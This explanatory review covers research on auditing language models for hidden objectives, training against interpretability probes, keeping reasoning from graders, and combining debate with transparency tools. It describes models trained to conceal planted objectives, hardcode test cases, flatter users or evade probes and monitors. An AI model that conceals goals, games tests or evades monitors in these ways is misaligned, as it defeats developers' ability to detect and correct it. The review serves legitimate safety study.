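In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a trained model. They trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and to act on them. For example, it believed that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate, and that reward models penalise a feature of the programming language Kotlin. The researchers then trained the model to hide both the beliefs and the behaviour.

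Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. One technique introduced in the study was to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. A model trained to withhold information when writing as the assistant may still disclose it when writing as someone else.

Four teams are too few to measure how much interpretability added to behavioural tests and searches of the training data, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Later researchers have used the model to test new tools. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's next-token predictions before and after fine-tuning and lists the tokens that have become more likely. For this model, they included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". The researchers could match these words against the list of 52 beliefs, but an auditor without that list would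 still have to work out what "chocolate" meant.

### Do internal tools help an auditor?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the audit many times with different tools. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from sample conversations.

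The researchers then trained the models not to confess to the behaviours they had been taught. Some models were trained only to imitate answers that revealed nothing, while others were also given examples of confessions to avoid. Using two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of hiding it, the researchers produced 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. With the best tool, 58.0% did. That tool had another model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, and didn't use the audited model's internals.

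Five tools did use the model's activations. Two added a vector to them, for example to make the model more honest, and the other three translated them into features, tokens or descriptions. The tools' average benefit depended on how the model had been trained.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Effect of internal tools on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 40.2% → 46.9% |
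| Conversations | Imitation only | 33.5% → 34.4% |
| Documents | Confessions as examples to avoid | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions as examples to avoid | −3.8 points |

The internal tools helped only with the easiest models. On one of these, which had learned to argue against AI regulation, an SAE raised the number of successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. But two of the tools that only supplied text raised it to 15 in 16.

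Sometimes the investigator had the internal evidence and failed to use it. In the model that hardcoded test cases, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the hardcoding. Steering a model towards honesty made matters worse, because the model often confessed to faults it didn't have.

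Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to use such tools better. But real audits may be harder, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave obvious traces in a model's activations, while a fault that develops gradually over a long training run might not.

Whether the fault shows in the model's written reasoning also matters. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and measured how often each model's reasoning openly used its bias. The more often it did, the more often an auditor without internal tools found the bias (rank correlation 0.79). Internal tools would be most valuable for models whose reasoning doesn't show the bias, but those models are harder to audit in general.

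### Should internal signals enter training?

If probes can find faults that a judge misses, a developer might want to train against the probes. Many safety researchers object because they want to keep interpretability as a held-out test, as a teacher keeps exam questions out of the homework.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gives the best version of this objection. If training on behaviour teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour, a developer can still check its reasoning, and then its activations. But if training on the activations teaches the model to hide misbehaviour there too, the developer has nothing left to check.

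Suppose that 20% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and that a held-out probe passes 95% of honest models and 10% of deceptive ones. Then 2.6% of the models that pass are deceptive. If training against the probe leaves just as many models deceptive but raises their pass rate to 90%, then 19% of the models that pass are deceptive. That is close to the 20% rate among all models, so the audit barely helps the developer screen out deceptive ones.

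A developer who keeps the probe out of the reward can still use it to discard a model that fails and train another. If the runs are independent, the share of deceptive models among those that pass stays at 2.6%, however many runs it takes. That share could rise if the developer kept adjusting the training method until a model passed, because this would also select for methods that produce deception the probe fails to detect.

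Nanda mainly argues that some goals are much easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behaviour. For example, a judge who reads a good answer can't tell whether the model acted well only because it knew it was in training. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. He also doubts that interpretability is yet much of a test to protect from training, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts. The modest results in *AuditBench* support this doubt, but they also weaken the claim that internals hold the best information about a model.

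If training against the probe actually made models more honest, so that only 2% of runs produced a deceptive model, then 1.9% of the models that passed would be deceptive even with the weakened audit. That is slightly better than holding the probe out. But a developer with no other test couldn't distinguish this case from the one where 19% of passing models are deceptive.

The two sides are closer on the details. Nanda worries most about methods that keep refitting the probe during training, because they could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. With a frozen probe, a developer can probably train a new one afterwards. The evidence so far is mixed. In one experiment with refitted probes, new probes were still highly accurate, but *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that policies easily evaded some simple probes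 as their responses grew longer.

Commenters also disagree about whether it is safer to use the probe's score only as a reward, without backpropagating through the probe. Nanda finds this less worrying and notes that an ordinary reward model is already much like a probe on the last layer. Another commenter expects it to be worse, because the policy might learn to evade probes in general instead of exploiting the quirks of one.

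Nanda wants more research before anyone uses these methods on frontier models. His critics reply that AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. When the goal is to reduce deception, the critics' caution seems right until there is a second detector that has been shown to still work after training. Caution matters less for a goal like tidier code, where a developer can check the result directly.

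### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

OpenAI already follows a similar principle for chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at actions and outputs. But if a grader penalises reasoning that mentions a cheat, the model can get a higher reward by cheating without mentioning it.

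On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published a set of guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one of them, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning. An AI judge that follows this rule may reward some cheating that the reasoning would have exposed. In return, a separate monitor can still read reasoning that the policy had no direct incentive to disguise.

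The rule is easy to break by accident. Earlier in the year, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs. OpenAI found little sign of damage but expected that enough such grading would make the reasoning less informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in its review.

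OpenAI also monitors activations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Probes first scan for suspicious patterns, other models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and people respond to the alerts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Goodfire researchers analyse its models during training runs and publish their findings.

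## Have these methods been combined, or used to train released models?

Debate and assisted evaluation can show a judge more of an answer's faults, but only those that a critic or assistant finds and puts into words. Researchers can use interpretability to look for signs that don't appear in the answer, such as activations that mark a claim as false. Each approach might therefore catch errors that the other misses. Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate already assumes that developers will need tools for examining a model's internals, because a debate can't reveal that a model is holding back.

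Suppose debate exposes 70% of wrong answers and a probe flags 60%. If their misses are independent and the developer rejects every answer that either method catches, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of wrong answers are accepted. Combining the methods also rejects more correct answers, almost 10% if each method alone rejects 5%.

The critic's and the probe's misses may well be correlated. In self-play, the critic is a copy of the policy, and the probe reads the same model's activations. If the model represents a wrong answer as right, the critic will probably miss the error and the probe has nothing to detect. Combining them helps most when the model internally represents something that its answer conceals.

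### Hubinger's combinations

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger distinguishes two ways training can fail. Outer alignment fails if developers would not like a model that really pursued the reward. Inner alignment fails if training produces a model that pursues something else and only appears to behave well. A better judge improves the reward, but a deceptive model could still earn that reward while pursuing a different goal.

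Most of the proposals have two parts. *a space of proposals for building safe advanced ai*, a post on the Alignment Forum, counts seven that pair debate, recursive reward modelling or amplification with a method for keeping the model's behaviour robust. These seven are the combinations closest to the methods discussed here, and one of them doesn't use recursion.

| Combination | Source of the reward | Protection against deception | Main doubt |
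|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with transparency tools | A person's verdict on the debate | Each debater inspects the other's internals and shows the judge any evidence of deception | Debaters sometimes have to argue for answers they don't believe |
| Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training | A person assisted by an earlier model | The assisted person estimates the risk of catastrophic behaviour, and training lowers that estimate | The policy may learn to look safe to the overseer |
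| Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | A person's feedback on one kind of task | The person inspects both the reward model and the policy, which stops when a situation is too unfamiliar | The person has no AI help with the inspection |
| Amplification and debate with relaxed adversarial training | Imitating an assisted person, plus a reward for winning debates | The assisted person's estimate of the risk, as above | A reward for changing people's minds may teach the model to trick them |

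In the last of these, debate is partly a training aid. A developer could gradually reduce the debate reward, so that the finished model mainly imitates the assisted person instead of trying to win arguments.

Hubinger also compares two ways of using the assisted person's inspection. A developer could inspect the model at intervals and start again if something looks wrong, but a model that has already become deceptive may hide the evidence before the next inspection. The developer could instead train the model on the inspection's result, which could push it away from deception before deception develops. But the model may learn to pass the inspection without becoming safer, as in the dispute over training against probes. The better choice depends on how early deception appears and how easily a model can hide it.

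### Debaters that inspect each other

The debate proposal also includes cross-examination, an idea from Barnes and Christiano. Bob can question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, which doesn't remember anything she has said since, and the judge sees the answers. Suppose Alice first uses "safe" to mean that a drug has no fatal side effects, and later to mean that it has no side effects at all. Bob can ask the earlier copy what she meant and expose the contradiction.

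In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Hubinger doubts this difference matters much in practice, because the result assumes arbitrarily strong debaters.

Transparency tools would let Bob inspect that earlier copy's internals as well as question it. He could then win by showing the judge evidence that Alice was trying to deceive. But Bob first has to learn what deception looks like, and the obvious way to teach him is to produce deceptive models, which the developer wants to avoid. Models with planted behaviours, such as the 56 in *AuditBench*, could supply some examples, although deception that arises naturally might look different.

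A rule against all deception wouldn't work either, because a debater may have to defend an answer it considers wrong. In a debate about an answer Alice has already chosen, the tools might be more useful against Bob. Critics in the training experiments learned to attack correct solutions. If Alice could show that Bob didn't believe his objection, the judge would have a reason to discount it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research agenda for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, suggests similar uses. Interpretability tools could highlight the claims in a model's reasoning that the model is least confident about, so that a human judge knows where to look. Each debater could also use the tools to argue that its opponent was lying or misleading the judge.

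The judge would still have to interpret such evidence carefully. Suppose one in ten of Alice's claims is false, and a probe flags 90% of her false claims and 5% of her true ones. Only two-thirds of the flagged claims would then be false, so a flag would be a good reason to question Alice further, but not to decide the debate against her.

Training could also teach Alice to evade the probe instead of telling the truth. A frozen reader like Goodfire's wouldn't help, since the evidence Bob needs may exist only in Alice's own activations. Shah and colleagues say the tools would need to withstand attempts to defeat them, and warn that training against an interpretability method makes that method unreliable as evidence that the finished model is safe.

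### Has anyone run such a combination?

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which models learned to debate while inspecting each other's activations, although one may exist. In 2025, Shah and colleagues considered interpretability too immature for this kind of use.

Researchers have combined these methods in simpler ways. Goodfire used an AI judge to reject unsuitable responses before its probes scored the rest. SOLiD used a probe to decide which answers an expert should label. Neither method had a critic that could examine evidence from inside the model and explain it to a judge.

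*AuditBench* comes closer, because it gave an AI investigator access to another model's activations. The tools had limited benefit, which suggests that giving a critic more information may achieve little unless the critic also learns to use it. This result doesn't rule out the debate proposal, since nobody trained the investigator to use the tools.

### Google DeepMind's plan

Shah and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for methods that use AI to improve human judgement of AI outputs. These methods aim to produce feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the model's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it.

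One of their examples is a model that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one. A second model could point to a few lines that don't achieve what the client wanted, and a person could decide whether the objection was valid.

They plan to focus on debate because its theory allows some research before superhuman models exist, and researchers can already test parts of it with current language models. They are more optimistic about improving the judge's feedback through debate than about controlling how a model generalises from poor feedback. They propose debates about difficult programming problems and factual claims, with human experts as judges.

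Such experiments need tasks of the right difficulty. If people can already judge the answers well, ordinary RLHF will probably work. If the task is too hard, current models may not argue well enough for debate training to get started. Some good answers may also have reasons nobody can put into words, for example because a model has learned a subtle pattern from a very large dataset. Debate would handle these badly, and improving the debaters might not help.

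The agenda also covers helping human raters. A rater who receives a persuasive explanation may defer to the model, as people did in several of the experiments Recchia and colleagues examined. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest studying how to present the help and which answers to send to human or AI raters. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher also presented an approach to helping raters.

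Human judgement would be too expensive for every answer, so the agenda also proposes cheaper AI judges. A developer could align one generation of model and then use it to judge the next. A misaligned judge might ignore the new model's bad behaviour, but it would have to do so reliably for the behaviour to survive training, because catching it half the time would probably be enough to train it away. Developers could test the judge by making small changes that introduce known faults into real outputs, then checking whether it detects them.

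During deployment, a cheap monitor could screen every output and send suspicious ones to a more expensive process such as debate. This saves money, but wrong answers that the monitor misses never reach debate. With the detection rates from the earlier example, a probe would flag 60% of wrong answers and debate would expose 70% of those, so the system would catch only 42%. If both methods checked every answer, they would catch 88%. The monitor therefore needs a very high detection rate, even if it raises many false alarms.

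Shah and colleagues call all of this a research agenda. The agenda is good evidence that Google DeepMind takes debate seriously, but not that the company used it to train a released Gemini model.

### Stated use in released models

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the company trained a released family of models. Google used the model itself to help with supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, partly to improve quality control. It also increased the compute for reinforcement learning and focused on verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards".

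A generative reward model usually writes its evaluation as text. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), it might score an answer three out of five or pick the better of two answers, and add reasons and suggestions for improvement. Gemini 2.5 therefore seems to be a clear case of AI feedback in production, possibly with written critiques.

Google's description is too general to show whether its training included anything like debate or recursive reward modelling.

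The description also doesn't show how much these rewards helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, and the Flash model gained 111, so the newer models should win about two thirds of comparisons with their predecessors. But *Gemini 2.5* attributes the models' overall gains to a combination of better data, more compute and algorithmic changes. LMArena users also prefer answers with headings and bold text, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean that the rewards became more accurate.

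The nearest example for internal signals is OpenAI's use of probes to monitor its frontier reinforcement learning runs. This applies interpretability during production training, but monitoring with probes doesn't make them part of the reward.

Developers may use critics, debate or internal rewards without disclosing it. A technical report can cover all of post-training in a few paragraphs, and companies have commercial reasons to leave out details. The lack of a public statement is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained without these methods.

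### Research that is close to production

Some research uses models or data from real products. CriticGPT found serious problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data, and the policy in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. They note that the judge and policy had similar architectures and training data. The experiment could be a reasonable model of one AI generation judging the next, but a person overseeing a superhuman model might fail in quite different ways from an AI judge.

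Open research has also produced DeepSeek-GRM, an AI judge described in *Sailing by the Stars*. It writes its own scoring principles, whereas people write the principles in constitutional AI. This lets the judge adapt its principles to each task, but it may also leave out one that would have exposed its mistake. The judge's existence doesn't show that DeepSeek used it to train a released model.

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) goes further by having the policy grade its own answers against a rubric, which removes the need for a separate reward model. The researchers report better performance on hard tasks, but they tested the method only on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In Zhou's experiments, a model that judged its own mathematics learned to write more convincing wrong answers. A rubric gives the judge more to check, but the policy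 may still learn to exploit any criterion it misapplies when grading.

Interpretability researchers have also worked with a complete training process. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute behind the open OLMo and Tülu models, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's post-training data and code to predict how preference training would change a model, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. According to Ai2, the fixes preserved the broader gains from training. This approach corrects the data instead of rewarding the model for having acceptable activations, so training doesn't directly reward the model for fooling a probe.

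Such work is much easier when the developer publishes everything, because outside researchers can trace an effect to a training example only if they have that example. They rarely have the training data for commercial models.

### Plans for outside assessment

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 may give some outsiders that access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the agreements with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems.

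While Goodfire monitors training runs, Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will investigate whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. This work could reveal a bad reward even if the model's ordinary answers looked fine. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

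Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's earlier promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements are also plans for assessment, so they don't show that any outside finding will change the reward in a production run.

Transluce has a separate plan for an AI assistant that investigates other models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training the assistant on many experiments with a particular model, then using RLVR on oversight tasks with verified answers. After further training, people could ask it whether the model had a hidden objective or was reward hacking on a particular input. The assistant would turn the question into a test and produce evidence that people had good reason to trust.

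This resembles an assistant in recursive reward modelling, except that much of its reward would come from verified answers. That should make it harder for it to earn reward by persuading people of something false. But the most important questions about a model's hidden aims may have no verified answers, so the assistant would have to generalise from tasks that have them.
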